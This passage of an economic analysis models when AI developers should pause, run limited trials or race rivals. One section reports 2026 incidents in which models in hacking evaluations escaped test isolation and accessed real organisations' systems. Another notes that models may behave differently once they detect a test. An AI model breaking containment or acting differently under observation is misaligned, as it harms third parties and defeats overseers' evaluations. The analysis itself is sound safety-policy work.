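Information gained by scaling is useful only to the extent that the developer can still act on it. If r is zero, the developer should wait whenever q is above 0.2, even if scaling would reveal everything about the system. If scaling always exposed the danger in time and the developer could reverse half of the harm, q would have to be above 0.7 for waiting to be the better choice. The condition assumes that the developer must choose between full scale and none. A smaller first step could provide information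 while putting less at risk, although some tests can cause the harm they are meant to detect.

### What existing models can teach about the next one

Both papers concern how widely people use AI. Training a more capable system is a different decision, and the same evidence can count as learning by scaling when the decision is about use and as learning by waiting when it is about training. Suppose a developer has released one model and is considering training a larger one. Regulators may be able to learn how the released model affects jobs or schools only by letting people use it, as Gans argues. But the developer can collect all of that information before it trains the larger model. Gans describes the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter as a call to pause adoption, although the letter proposed a pause in training. Someone who accepts his whole argument could still support a pause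 in training while encouraging people to use existing models.

People can use existing models to answer a question about the next one if the answer doesn't depend much on how capable the model is. A company can ask security experts to test whether its staff could steal a file of model parameters, and the result will apply to a larger file stored in the same way. It can hide faults in code written by a current model and count how many its reviewers catch. A hospital can practise working without its AI tools for a week. These exercises help show how much harm people could prevent or reverse if a later system turned out to be dangerous.

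Other answers may change with capability. Reviewers who catch most of a current model's faults may miss those of a system that writes code they can't follow. A safety test may stop working once a model can distinguish it from ordinary use. Researchers can try to predict when a new ability will appear, but they can't study how a system would use it until one has it. For such questions, Gans's requirement that the process work the same way inside and outside the lab becomes a requirement that it work the same way in small and large models.

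Researchers can check that requirement with models that already exist. They could give testers only the smaller models in a series, ask them to predict which serious problems the largest one would have, and compare the predictions with what people later found. Suppose the testers foresaw three problems in ten, without many false alarms. If the next model resembled the last, q would be about 0.3, and in the training-run example waiting would be worth 55, slightly more than scaling now if no harm could be reversed. If they foresaw only one in ten, waiting would be worth 45. Such an estimate could still be too high, because it leaves out problems nobody has found yet, and the most serious problems may be ones smaller models don't have at all.

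Fisher and Hanemann's distinction between the benefits and costs of development is less helpful for AI than it was for land. Drilling for oil and studying a rare plant are separate activities, but in AI the benefit and the danger may come from the same ability. A system that is good at finding flaws in software can help engineers repair them or criminals exploit them, so a developer that has to build the system to learn how useful it is may have to do the same to learn how dangerous it is.

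A developer can, however, train a system without releasing it. If it keeps the parameters secure and tests the system before anyone relies on it, it may learn a great deal while it can still delete the file. Both r and z could then be high, in which case the condition favours training even if the developer would also learn something by waiting. If the developer publishes the parameters, r is close to zero. Anything the public then discovers comes too late to reverse the release, so only what the developer could have learned beforehand counts in the decision.

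## How large a test to run when the test itself can do harm

Instead of waiting or scaling fully, a developer can train a system and run a limited trial, such as a few weeks on isolated computers or access for a small group of users, then decide about full scale. The developer may learn things from the trial that it could not learn by waiting, but a dangerous system may do its damage during the trial.

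Suppose that in the training-run example a trial in period one shows for certain whether the system is safe. If the system is dangerous, the trial sets off the full loss of 500 with probability h. The trial earns nothing itself, so it is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × h × 500 = 90 − 50h.

Scaling now is worth 50, so the trial is better if h is below 0.8. Waiting is worth 40 + 50q, where q is the chance that waiting exposes a dangerous system, so the trial is better than waiting if h is below 1 − q. If h is 0.3, the trial is worth 75, and waiting is better only if q is above 0.7.

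The limit on h is as high as 0.8 because a developer that scales now runs the whole danger anyway. The limit is much stricter when the system looks so dangerous that the developer would otherwise not scale at all. If the loss were 5,000 instead of 500, a developer without news would refuse to scale. The trial would be worth 90 − 500h, which is better than refusing only if h is below 0.18. With the original loss but an even chance of danger, the trial would be worth 50 − 250h, and h would have to be below 0.2.

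### The best size for a trial

Few trials settle the question completely, and a developer can choose how large to make them. Let x be the size of the trial, measured in users or computing power, for example. Let I(x) be what its information would be worth if the trial could do no harm. Let p be the chance that the system is dangerous, h(x) the chance that a trial of size x sets off the harm if it is, and L the loss. Compared with waiting, the trial adds

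I(x) − p × h(x) × L.

The developer should enlarge the trial as long as the next unit of size adds more to the value of the information than to the expected harm. At the best size, unless it is zero or full scale, the two are equal:

I′(x) = p × L × h′(x).

The best size is zero if the expected harm is at least as large as the value of the information, I(x), at every size x. Checking only very small trials is not enough, because they may yield too little information to change any decision. I(x) can therefore stay at zero for small trials and rise for larger ones.

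Suppose a trial uses a share x of full scale and reveals a dangerous system with probability √x, through either a warning sign or the harm itself. A dangerous system does the harm with probability x. For a developer that would learn nothing by waiting, the information is worth 50√x and the expected harm is 50x. The difference is largest when x is a quarter, where the trial is worth 40 + 25 − 12.5 = 52.5, only slightly more than scaling now. If the probability of harm were x² instead of x, small trials would be safer, the best size would be about 0.4, and the trial would be worth about 64.

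Learning by waiting makes the best trial smaller. If waiting alone has an even chance of revealing the danger, half of the trial's warnings are redundant. The information is then worth only 25√x, while the expected harm is still 50x, so the best size falls from a quarter to a sixteenth. A dangerous system might also give no sign until it did the harm. The information would then never be worth more than the expected harm, and a trial of any size would be no better than waiting.

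Precautions that lower h(x) can also lower I(x). Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A longer trial in which the system uses real tools provides more information but risks more harm. Developers can avoid part of this trade-off by building realistic simulations with no connection to the outside world.

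### Trials with a limited loss

Economists who study tests before an investment usually assume that the test costs money but does no damage. *Valuing Options to Learn* (Murto, 2004) models a firm that can pay for exploratory drilling before it develops an oil field of unknown size. The information is worth most at intermediate oil prices, and almost nothing when the price is so low that the firm would not develop the field whatever it found, or so high that it would develop the field regardless. The firm may also do better to postpone the drilling, which delays the expense but risks learning that it should have started earlier.

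*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) presents a similar model from the economics of AI products, in which a company can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait for better models. Deployment earns money at once but ties the company to a system that may benefit only partly from later progress. A pilot earns nothing, but the company learns how to prepare its data, check the system's output and train its staff. The pilot is better than waiting if its cost is less than the value this knowledge is expected to add to the later decision.

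In one of Tewari's invented cases, the pilot costs 0.12 and raises the value of the later decision by about 0.22. With that cost subtracted, the pilot is worth 0.117, compared with 0.014 for waiting and −0.098 for deploying at once. These figures assume that the installed system captures a fifth of later progress. If it captured four-fifths, deploying at once would be the best choice, worth 0.358.

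Tewari, whose firm invests in AI companies, assumes that the company can abandon the pilot and lose no more than it spent. That is reasonable for a shop trying out a tool for answering customers' questions, but not for a test of a dangerous system, where outsiders may bear most of the loss and the budget does not limit it. In the training-run example, a test that cost 1 to run and had an h of 0.3 would have an expected loss of 16, of which 15 would be harm. The pilot also provides a different kind of knowledge, because the company gets better at using AI, whereas the developer in the training-run example learns whether to go ahead at all.

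### Steps towards an unknown threshold

A developer that builds a series of ever larger systems is running a sequence of trials. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, studied a sequence of this kind in climate policy. Each rise in temperature may cross an unknown tipping point, beyond which the climate changes irreversibly. An earlier version of the model appears in Lemoine and Traeger (2012), *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*. If the world has reached temperature T safely, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between T and an upper limit M, the chance that warming to T′ crosses it is

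(T′ − T)/(M − T).

In the main case, the upper limit for the threshold is 4.27°C. A rise of half a degree has about a 15 percent chance of crossing the threshold if it starts from 1°C, but 39 percent if it starts from 3°C. Each safe step rules out the range already covered, which makes it more likely that the threshold lies just ahead.

Suppose an AI developer can scale up in ten steps, and a threshold is equally likely to lie in any of them. A safe step earns 100, while crossing the threshold costs 500 and ends the programme. The first step has a one-in-ten chance of crossing. If the first four steps are safe, the fifth has a one-in-six chance, which makes its expected gain zero. If that is safe too, the sixth has a one-in-five chance, which makes its expected gain negative. The developer should therefore stop after four or five steps, even though nothing has gone wrong.

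This depends on being sure that there is a threshold in the range. If the developer gave even odds that there was none, the chance of crossing would be 5 percent at the first step and only about 9 percent at the tenth, so it should take all ten. Two developers with the same clean record could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and they could not tell from the record alone which of them was right. They would need evidence about how dangerous abilities arise, such as whether they grow smoothly with scale or appear suddenly.

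In Lemoine and Traeger's simulations, the best carbon tax for 2015 was about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide without tipping points and up to $14 with them, mainly because additional emissions made crossing one more likely. They also found that it can be best to stay for a long time at the highest temperature that has proved safe, because only further warming brings a new risk. But this requires precise control, and when they included the delay between emissions and warming, the best policy no longer held the temperature constant. An AI developer may also overshoot, because it can choose exactly how much computing power to use but not exactly how capable the resulting system will be.

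### When the harm arrives late

Lemoine and Traeger's planner finds out at once whether a step has crossed the threshold. Liski and Salanié (2026) drop this assumption in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*. They compare the planner's position to skating on thin ice that holds for a while after the first crack. The damage depends on how far the skater is from the shore when the ice breaks. In their model, the planner cannot see whether a catastrophe has been triggered. They use "legacy" for the probability that past steps have already triggered one, given that none has happened yet.

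Suppose that, in the ten-step example with a threshold that certainly exists, harm follows a crossing after three years on average, with a constant chance of arriving at any moment. A developer takes four steps at three-month intervals and sees no harm by three months after the last. If one of those steps crossed the threshold, the chance that the harm is still pending ranges from 72 percent for the first step to 92 percent for the fourth. Each step had a prior chance of one in ten of crossing the threshold, so the probability that one of them did and no harm has yet appeared is 0.1 × (0.72 + 0.78 + 0.85 + 0.92) = 0.33. The probability that the threshold lies beyond the fourth step is 0.6. The legacy, meaning the chance that the developer has already crossed the threshold given that no harm has appeared, is therefore 0.33/0.93, or about 35 percent.

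If the same developer had waited three years after each step, the legacy would be about 9 percent. At either pace, the developer would have taken four steps without visible harm, but the faster pace leaves little time for harm to appear. With no lag, the legacy would be zero in both cases.

When the planner's best course is to keep going and then stop for good, Liski and Salanié show that the stopping point satisfies

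marginal gain = k × [(1 − π) × λ × D + π × D′].

Here π is the legacy, λ is the chance per unit that going further crosses the threshold, given that no earlier step has, and D is the damage from a catastrophe. D′ is the increase in that damage for each further unit the planner has gone when the catastrophe strikes, and k, which is below 1, discounts damage that arrives late. If π is zero, this becomes the trial-size condition, which compares the gain from a slightly larger step with the chance of triggering the harm times the loss. If the gain is too small even at the lowest level where a threshold could lie, a planner with no legacy should not enter the risky range.

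Liski and Salanié find that the best response to a high legacy depends on how much retreating would reduce the damage. If retreating would do little, a planner with a higher legacy should go further, to enjoy the benefits while they last. If retreating would reduce the damage substantially, a planner with a high legacy should pull back, wait while the legacy falls, and then return. In a simulated pandemic where retreating substantially reduces the damage, the planner imposes a complete lockdown, which lasts longer when the legacy is higher, and later lets infections rise to their original level but no further.

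The same distinction determines what a pause is worth to an AI developer. Suppose that restricting its latest system costs 10 a year and would reduce any harm that arrived during the restriction from 500 to 100. A pending harm has a 28 percent chance of arriving within a year. The fast developer has a legacy of 35 percent, so a restriction avoids an expected loss of about 40 in the first year and is worth its cost. The slow developer has a legacy of 9 percent, so a restriction avoids slightly less than 10 and is not quite worth it. If the parameters were already public and a restriction could not reduce the harm, neither developer would gain from it.

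The argument for continuing when retreat is useless applies less well to AI. In Liski and Salanié's model there is only one catastrophe, so a planner that has probably already triggered it has little more to lose by taking another step. A developer's next system could cause a different or greater harm. The planner in the model also learns only from whether the catastrophe happens, whereas a developer could use a pause to look for signs of damage.

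### Tests that affected real systems in 2026

In 2026, AI developers disclosed several tests that had affected other organisations' computer systems. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), Anthropic said in July that three of its models had accessed or interacted with the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left a connection open. Two of the organisations did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive information.

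OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents the week before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform, according to a 2026 IBTimes UK article about AI company employees who feared that unreleased models were unsafe.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had missed it in its first search of roughly 141,000 test records and found it in August. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

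These incidents show that a developer cannot assume h is zero just because it meant to isolate a test. The models in Anthropic's four incidents also ran without the safeguards that the company adds to its released models, as is standard in tests of hacking ability. Removing safeguards lets testers see what a system can do but leaves less to stop the system if the isolation fails, so removing them can raise both I(x) and h(x).

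The incidents do not provide a value for h. In the training-run example, h is the chance that a dangerous system causes the full loss during a trial. For an isolated test, that is the chance that the isolation fails, multiplied by the chance that the system then causes the loss. The incidents are evidence about the first chance, and Anthropic found no lasting harm from its July cases. Even the first chance is hard to estimate from them. Dividing the four incidents by the 481 million records would be misleading, because many of those records came from work other than hacking tests. All four incidents also occurred in evaluations that the same partner built, so they may reflect one recurring mistake rather than a general failure rate.

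The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, so anyone who judged Anthropic's tests by their known record in June would have counted that one as safe. The lag in Liski and Salanié's model is different, because everyone there recognises the catastrophe once it happens, but both lags make a clean record weaker evidence of safety.

The risk that a test does harm gives a developer another reason to pause between tests, even when retreat could not reduce harm already done. During a pause, the developer can search the last test's records and repair faults before the next one. Anthropic suspended some of its evaluations after the July findings partly for that purpose. In the training-run example, a pause that reduced h from 0.3 to 0.15 would be worth 7.5, so the developer should pause if the pause costs less than that.

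## What waiting is worth when a rival may move first

In the analysis so far, a developer that delays loses time and income but keeps its opportunity to scale. A rival that scales first can take away most of that opportunity, and if the rival's system is dangerous, the developer suffers the harm as well. Economists have a standard rule for how long an investor with no rivals should wait. Competition usually, but not always, shortens that wait.

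### The threshold for a lone investor

In a model that the economists McDonald and Siegel published in 1986, and that Dixit and Pindyck's book later made standard, a firm can pay an unrecoverable cost I at any time for a project worth V. The value V moves up and down at random, so the firm knows what the project is worth today but not what it will be worth next year. The firm chooses a target X and invests when V first reaches it. A dollar received at that moment is worth (V/X)^β today, where β is a number above 1 that depends on the interest rate, how much V fluctuates and what delay costs. The plan is therefore worth

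(X − I) × (V/X)^β.

A higher target means a larger profit that arrives later, if at all. The two effects balance when

X = I × β/(β − 1).

This is the Dixit-Pindyck threshold. Pindyck illustrates it with an interest rate of 4 percent, a project that pays its owner 4 percent of its value each year, and a project value that typically moves by 20 percent a year. Then β is 2, so the firm should invest only when the project is worth twice its cost. If the project costs 1 and is worth 1 today, a plan to invest when its value reaches 1.5 is worth 0.22. Waiting until it reaches 2 is worth 0.25, and waiting until it reaches 3 is worth 0.22.

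If the project's value fluctuates by 30 percent a year instead of 20, the threshold rises to about 2.8 times the cost, because the firm has more to gain by waiting to see what happens. If the project pays 8 percent a year instead of 4, the threshold falls to about 1.4 times the cost, because the firm loses more income while it waits.

In *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, Gries and Naudé (2022) apply this rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They argue that progress in AI comes in jumps rather than small random steps. For example, advances in deep learning set off a boom after 2006, and the Lighthill Report, a critical British review, ended an earlier one in 1973. In their model, a firm spends a fixed amount on research each year, and the profit it could earn by launching its system jumps up or down at random. The firm launches when the value of those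 profits reaches β/(β − 1) times everything it has spent so far.

Gries and Naudé find that larger or more frequent jumps have a "generally ambiguous" effect on waiting, whereas larger fluctuations favour waiting in Pindyck's example. More frequent jumps can bring the launch forward if breakthroughs outweigh backlashes, because the firm then reaches its threshold sooner. They conclude that AGI may take too long and cost too much for most private firms, which would leave its development to governments and a few very large companies. The model does not establish this, since it contains no estimate of what AGI would cost or earn. In the model, the threshold also rises with money that the firm has already spent and cannot recover, which would not normally be a reason to postpone a launch. The firm also has no rival that responds to its choices.

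### How competition shortens the wait, and when it does not

The threshold calculation can include a rival as a chance of losing the project. Suppose a rival takes the whole opportunity at a rate of 8 percent a year, and keep Pindyck's original figures for everything else. Then β rises from 2 to 3, and the firm should invest when the project is worth 1.5 times its cost. At a rate of 20 percent a year, β is 4 and the threshold is 1.33 times the cost.

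That rival moves at random, but one that thinks ahead can remove the value of waiting altogether. Suppose the first firm to invest takes everything and both face the same cost. Neither can wait until the project is worth twice its cost, because the other would invest at 1.9 times. To move before that, a firm would have to invest at 1.8 times, and so on until the project is worth no more than it costs. Economists call it preemption when each firm moves early to stop the other from moving first.

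*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) shows that rivals may instead wait longer than a single firm would. In the model, two firms can invest in competing research projects, and the first to succeed wins a patent whose value fluctuates. Investing does not guarantee success, so a firm that starts second may still win. An earlier draft (Weeds, 1999) describes two kinds of equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither firm wants to change given the other's. In one kind, one firm invests before the other, and competition reduces the value of waiting. In the other, both firms delay because investing first would start a race.

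Rivalry can make laboratories wait when a single laboratory would not. Suppose two laboratories can each pay 40 to compete for a patent that is worth 100 now and will be worth either 150 or 10 next year, with equal chances. A laboratory with no rival should start now, which yields 60, because waiting yields an expected 0.5 × (150 − 40) = 55. Two laboratories that start together each win half the time, so starting now yields an expected 50 − 40 = 10 each. If both wait, and start only if the patent rises in value, each can expect 0.5 × (75 − 40) = 17.5. Neither gains by starting first if the other can join at once, because its expected payoff would fall from 17.5 to 10.

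The delay disappears if the first to start always wins, because starting first is then worth 60. Likewise, AI developers would both delay only if each could see the other start and still catch up. That is more plausible for a training run that takes months than for a finished system that a company could release overnight.

### A rival in the training-run example

The figures in the training-run example have so far covered gains and harms to everybody. Now suppose that the developer counts only the gains it collects itself, but still counts the whole harm. If it waits, a rival scales first with probability p and takes all the gains, while the one-in-ten chance of losing 500 remains. If the rival does not move, waiting is worth 90 as before. Waiting is therefore worth

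(1 − p) × 90 − p × 0.1 × 500 = 90 − 140p

to the developer. Scaling now is worth 50 and shuts the rival out, so the developer should wait only if p is below 2/7, or about 29 percent.

For society, the rival's gains count as much as the developer's. If the rival scales first, society gets 10 + 90 − 50 = 50, so waiting is worth 90 − 40p, which is more than 50 whenever p is below 1. When p is between 2/7 and 1, the developer and society disagree about whether to wait. At p = 0.5, for instance, waiting is worth 70 to society but only 20 to the developer.

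A careless rival also affects whether society should prefer waiting. If the rival's system has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous instead of 10 percent, society gets 10 + 80 − 100 = −10 when the rival scales first. Waiting is then worth 90 − 100p to society, which should prefer it only if p is below 0.4. Above that, society is better off if a safer developer moves first to keep the careless rival out. But two rivals may both believe they are the safer developer, and at least one of them would be wrong.

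These calculations assume that scaling first stops the rival. If the rival would scale anyway, with a separate one-in-ten danger, scaling now is worth only 50 − 50p to the developer, even if it keeps all the gains. The limit on p rises from 2/7 to 4/9 because moving first no longer removes the rival's danger.

The probability p that the rival moves first depends on what the rival expects the developer to do, whereas the toxicity of a chemical is fixed. If two similar developers each estimate p at 0.2, both wait, and both turn out to have overestimated the risk of being overtaken. If a rumour raises both estimates to 0.3, both scale, and each takes the other's decision as proof that the rumour was right.

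### When everyone shares the disaster

Formal models of an AI race go back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which competing developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. They choose only once, so they can't respond to what a rival does. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds market structure to this kind of model. Each firm divides its resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first. When the same total resources are split among more firms, they put a larger share into speed, which raises the chance of disaster if anyone reaches AGI. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. The danger posed by a rival therefore depends partly on the competition itself and isn't fixed like the 10 percent in the training-run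 example.

Tan (2026) concludes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that in a race where developers would share a catastrophe, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether they go ahead. Tan argues that earlier models of competing investors, including Grenadier's *Option Exercise Games* (2002), don't show this because they limit a failed investor's loss to the money invested.

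In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy AGI worth V. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π. If it fails, each player loses D, whoever deployed. The player that comes second gets a share S of the prize, which Tan takes to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are

Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player prefers to go first if the first amount is larger. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both, so it cancels, leaving the condition

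V > I / [(1 − 2S)π].

If the prize V is above this preemption threshold, each player wants to deploy before the other, however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V is above a second threshold, [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π], which depends on D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region" because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

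With a 90 percent chance of success, a cost of 10, a loss of 500 and nothing for second place, the suicide region runs from a prize of about 11 to about 67. Raising the loss to 5,000 leaves the lower limit unchanged but raises the upper limit to about 567, so in Tan's terms a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring anyone.

The table shows one player's payoffs with these figures, and adds the case where neither player deploys.

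| Prize | Loss if it fails | Deploy first | Rival deploys first | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | −51 | −50 | 0 |
| 40 | 500 | −24 | −50 | 0 |
| 100 | 500 | 30 | −50 | 0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | −20 | −100 | 0 |

With a prize of 40, which is inside the suicide region, a player sure that its rival will deploy should go first and lose 24 instead of 50, while a player sure that its rival will hold back should also hold back and lose nothing. It is therefore self-enforcing for both players to deploy, and also for both to hold back. Tan assumes that somebody will deploy, so the comparison leaves out the last column.

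Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in a 2025 RAND paper that Tan discusses, include the choice to hold back and find that the players' incentives depend on the size of the disaster. With a prize of 100 and a loss of 500, the players face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each should deploy whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither deployed. If the loss is 1,000, deploying is worth −20 to a player whose rival holds back, so once both hold back, neither has a reason to deploy. Abraham and colleagues find that this happens when the harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes players who have not yet started to race, whereas in his the rival is already accelerating.

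### When waiting makes disaster less likely

The loss cancels only if disaster is equally likely whether or not the player waits. Suppose instead that a player with a prize of 40 believes its rival will deploy with probability p if it holds back, and that otherwise nobody will. Holding back is then worth −0.1pD and deploying is worth 26 − 0.1D, so the player should hold back if

0.1 × (1 − p) × D > 26.

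At p = 0.9, the player should hold back if the loss is above 2,600. At p = 0.99, the loss has to be above 26,000. Tan's case is p = 1, the only value at which no loss is large enough. So even a player that is nearly certain of being overtaken can have reason to hold back, if the catastrophe is large enough and the player counts all of it.

The training-run example gives the same result. With a loss of 500, the developer should wait if p is below 2/7. With a loss of 5,000, scaling now is worth −400 and waiting is worth 90 − 590p, so the developer should wait if p is below about 0.83.

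Waiting can also lower the risk when the rival is certain to deploy. If a rival that feels less hurried does two more months of safety work, its chance of success might rise from 90 to 92 percent. With a prize of 40, the player should then wait if the loss is above 1,300. Tan's model could include this effect, since it assumes that the chance of success rises with time spent on safety research. But it compares going first with coming second at a single moment, when the chance of success is the same for both, and does not put a value on waiting for more research.

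Tan also considers players who think they are safer than their rivals. For them, going first has an added benefit, the "saviour premium", which equals the loss from a catastrophe, D, times the difference between the two players' chances of success. If a player puts its own chance at 90 percent and its rival's at 80 percent, and the loss is 500, the premium is 50. A larger loss makes this player hurry more. If a player instead thinks its rival is safer, the premium is negative, and a larger loss makes it more willing to let the rival go first.

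This weakens Tan's claim that a "warning shot", a serious but limited AI accident, would not slow the race. If each player was sure that the other would deploy regardless, an accident that only raised their estimates of D would change nothing. But if each saw some chance that the other would hold back, a higher estimate of D could tip both towards restraint. An accident might also lower p directly, by making each player expect the other to be more careful, though it could raise p if each player believes it is the safer one.

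### Changing what the winner gains or risks

One of the two remedies Tan considers is a liability that falls only on the player that deploys, so that it does not cancel out. Because nobody could collect damages after a global catastrophe, the player would deposit money beforehand and forfeit the deposit by deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit should be 2D, because each of the two players would lose D in the disaster. With the earlier figures, the deposit is 1,000 and raises the preemption threshold from 11 to 122, where deployment breaks even for the two players together.

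Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that the rule is more practical for limited disasters. But the figure of 2D comes from an equation in which a player loses its deposit only if the system fails, whereas in the scheme he describes, a player that deploys without a certificate loses it either way. A deposit of 2(1 − π)D, or 100 instead of 1,000, would then have the same effect. That could still be far too large for an existential risk, but it makes the scheme more practical for smaller risks.

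The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, an agreement to distribute very large profits from AI. The preemption threshold rises with the share S that goes to the player in second place. In the example, it reaches 122 when S is about 45 percent. With equal shares, neither player gains by going first, however large the prize.

Sharing has a similar effect in the training-run example. Suppose the developer and its rival split the gains of period two equally, whoever scales. Scaling now is then worth 10 + 45 − 50 = 5 to the developer. Waiting is worth 45 if the rival holds back and 45 − 50 = −5 if the rival scales, or 45 − 50p on average. With sharing, the developer should wait if p is below 0.8, compared with 2/7 when the winner takes everything. Sharing works only if each side expects the winner to share, and that may be hard to believe of a rival whose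 lead would also give it military or political power.

Tan expects monitoring to help early in a race and do harm at the end, because a player that can see its rival is years behind has no need to hurry, while one that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize sharing.

### How far two firms go when both can stop

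At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what keeps two firms from halting when both want to.

In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may occur and permanently end all profits. The risk depends on how far the leading firm has advanced. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

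A firm that goes slightly further raises all its later profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. It should stop when the hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of further progress, reaches that percentage. The percentage depends on the rival's position, which gives two limits on how far the race goes if each firm can see immediately when the other stops.

The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain a firm gets from its own progress, so the last firm still advancing has at least as much reason to continue as it would if its rival had never advanced. The upper limit is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop too. Neither firm goes beyond this point, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and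 have no reason to go on alone.

In one of their examples, the value of a firm's technology grows by about 35 percent with each unit of progress, and a lead of one unit gives it 73 percent of the market. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by about half with each unit. The table below shows the results from their formulas and adds the point that would be best for the two firms if they could agree to stop together.

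| Where the firms stop | Units of progress | Hazard at that point | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best joint stopping point | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Lower limit | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

With these figures, there is an equilibrium in which both firms go to the upper limit. Even with perfect information about each other, they do not stop at the point they would both prefer, because each still gains by being slightly ahead. That preferred point takes into account only the profits the firms would lose in a disaster. It would be earlier if it also included other people's losses.

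### Slow news and low trust

If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the firm that stops first falls behind during the delay and remains exposed to the danger. If the delay is long enough, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster strikes, although equilibria in which they stop also remain.

Endless racing is self-enforcing only if firms are slow enough to notice that a rival has stopped, and the delay required depends on the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical case, with time measured in years, a continuing race ends in disaster after one year on average, and the average delay must exceed 15 years. With shorter delays, racing is so dangerous that a firm would rather stop, even if there is only a small chance that its rival will notice in time. If disaster took 20 months on average, the threshold would fall to 7 years, so firms developing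 a less dangerous technology would have to notice sooner to be sure of stopping.

Even when news travels fast, each firm would rather stop second, so both may continue past the upper limit for a while. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in news, as long as competition keeps hurting the firm that falls behind.

Doubts about the rival do more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. With the same figures and an average delay of two years, there are three zones.

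| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| About 9% to 17% | Firms that are willing to stop may do so at once, or may race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Stopping at once is an equilibrium, and endless racing between two willing firms becomes less likely as trust rises |

At even odds, the chance that two firms willing to stop would still race forever is at most about 4 percent. A firm should take the chance of stopping once its trust reaches these low thresholds, but that much trust does not make the world safe. At even odds, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of the two firms would never stop, and in this example one is enough to cause the disaster.

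Faster news about whether a rival has stopped does not always help. Suppose there is about an 8 percent chance that the rival is willing to stop. If news takes three years on average, the two firms can both stop at an agreed moment, because waiting to check on the other would take too long. If it takes one year, the wait is short enough that each firm prefers to keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes six months, a firm gains by stopping first, because a willing rival will follow soon enough. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore end an informal agreement to stop, while a large improvement would make the agreement unnecessary.

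### Why the two models disagree

Tan finds that greater danger does not deter deployment, while in Fudenberg and Koh's main model it makes firms stop sooner. In their first example, doubling the hazard lowers the upper limit from 3.5 units of progress to 1.7. The results differ because the rivals respond differently when one side holds back. Tan's player expects its rival to deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster, so holding back achieves nothing. When one of Fudenberg and Koh's firms stops at the upper limit, its rival stops too, and the danger ends.

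Changing this assumption can make each model produce the other's result. When trust is very low, Fudenberg and Koh's firms race to disaster for much the same reason as Tan's players, since neither believes that its own restraint will affect the other. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that persists after both firms have stopped. In that case, the firms respond only to how much further progress would increase the danger, so a severe but constant hazard does not stop them. A higher background danger even prolongs the race, because the firms have less to lose.

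Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a firm cannot restart also fits AI companies poorly, since they could end a pause at any time. They point out that the upper limit no longer holds without this assumption. The threat of restarting could support a race beyond that limit, but it could also enforce an earlier stop, since each firm would know that the other could restart if it cheated.

All of these papers present theoretical models. Tan's chart marks the present AI race as a point inside the suicide region, but he has no estimates of the prize, the loss or the chance of success to justify placing it there. Fudenberg and Koh choose their figures to illustrate the mathematics. Nobody has measured p either, and a developer's own estimate needs checking, because a company that wants to scale has a reason to exaggerate how close its rivals are. In the training-run example, raising p from 25 to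 30 percent changes the better choice from waiting to scaling.

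## Hazards that continue during a delay, and safety research that uses it

In the training-run example, the system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous whenever the developer scales it, so waiting can reveal the danger but not reduce it. A real developer can also use a delay for safety research, though other dangers may continue during that time.

### Waiting to learn and waiting to repair

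Suppose that one period of safety research halves the chance of danger, from 10 percent to 5, but tells the developer nothing about whether this particular system is safe. The developer will then scale in period two regardless, and waiting is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 = 70,

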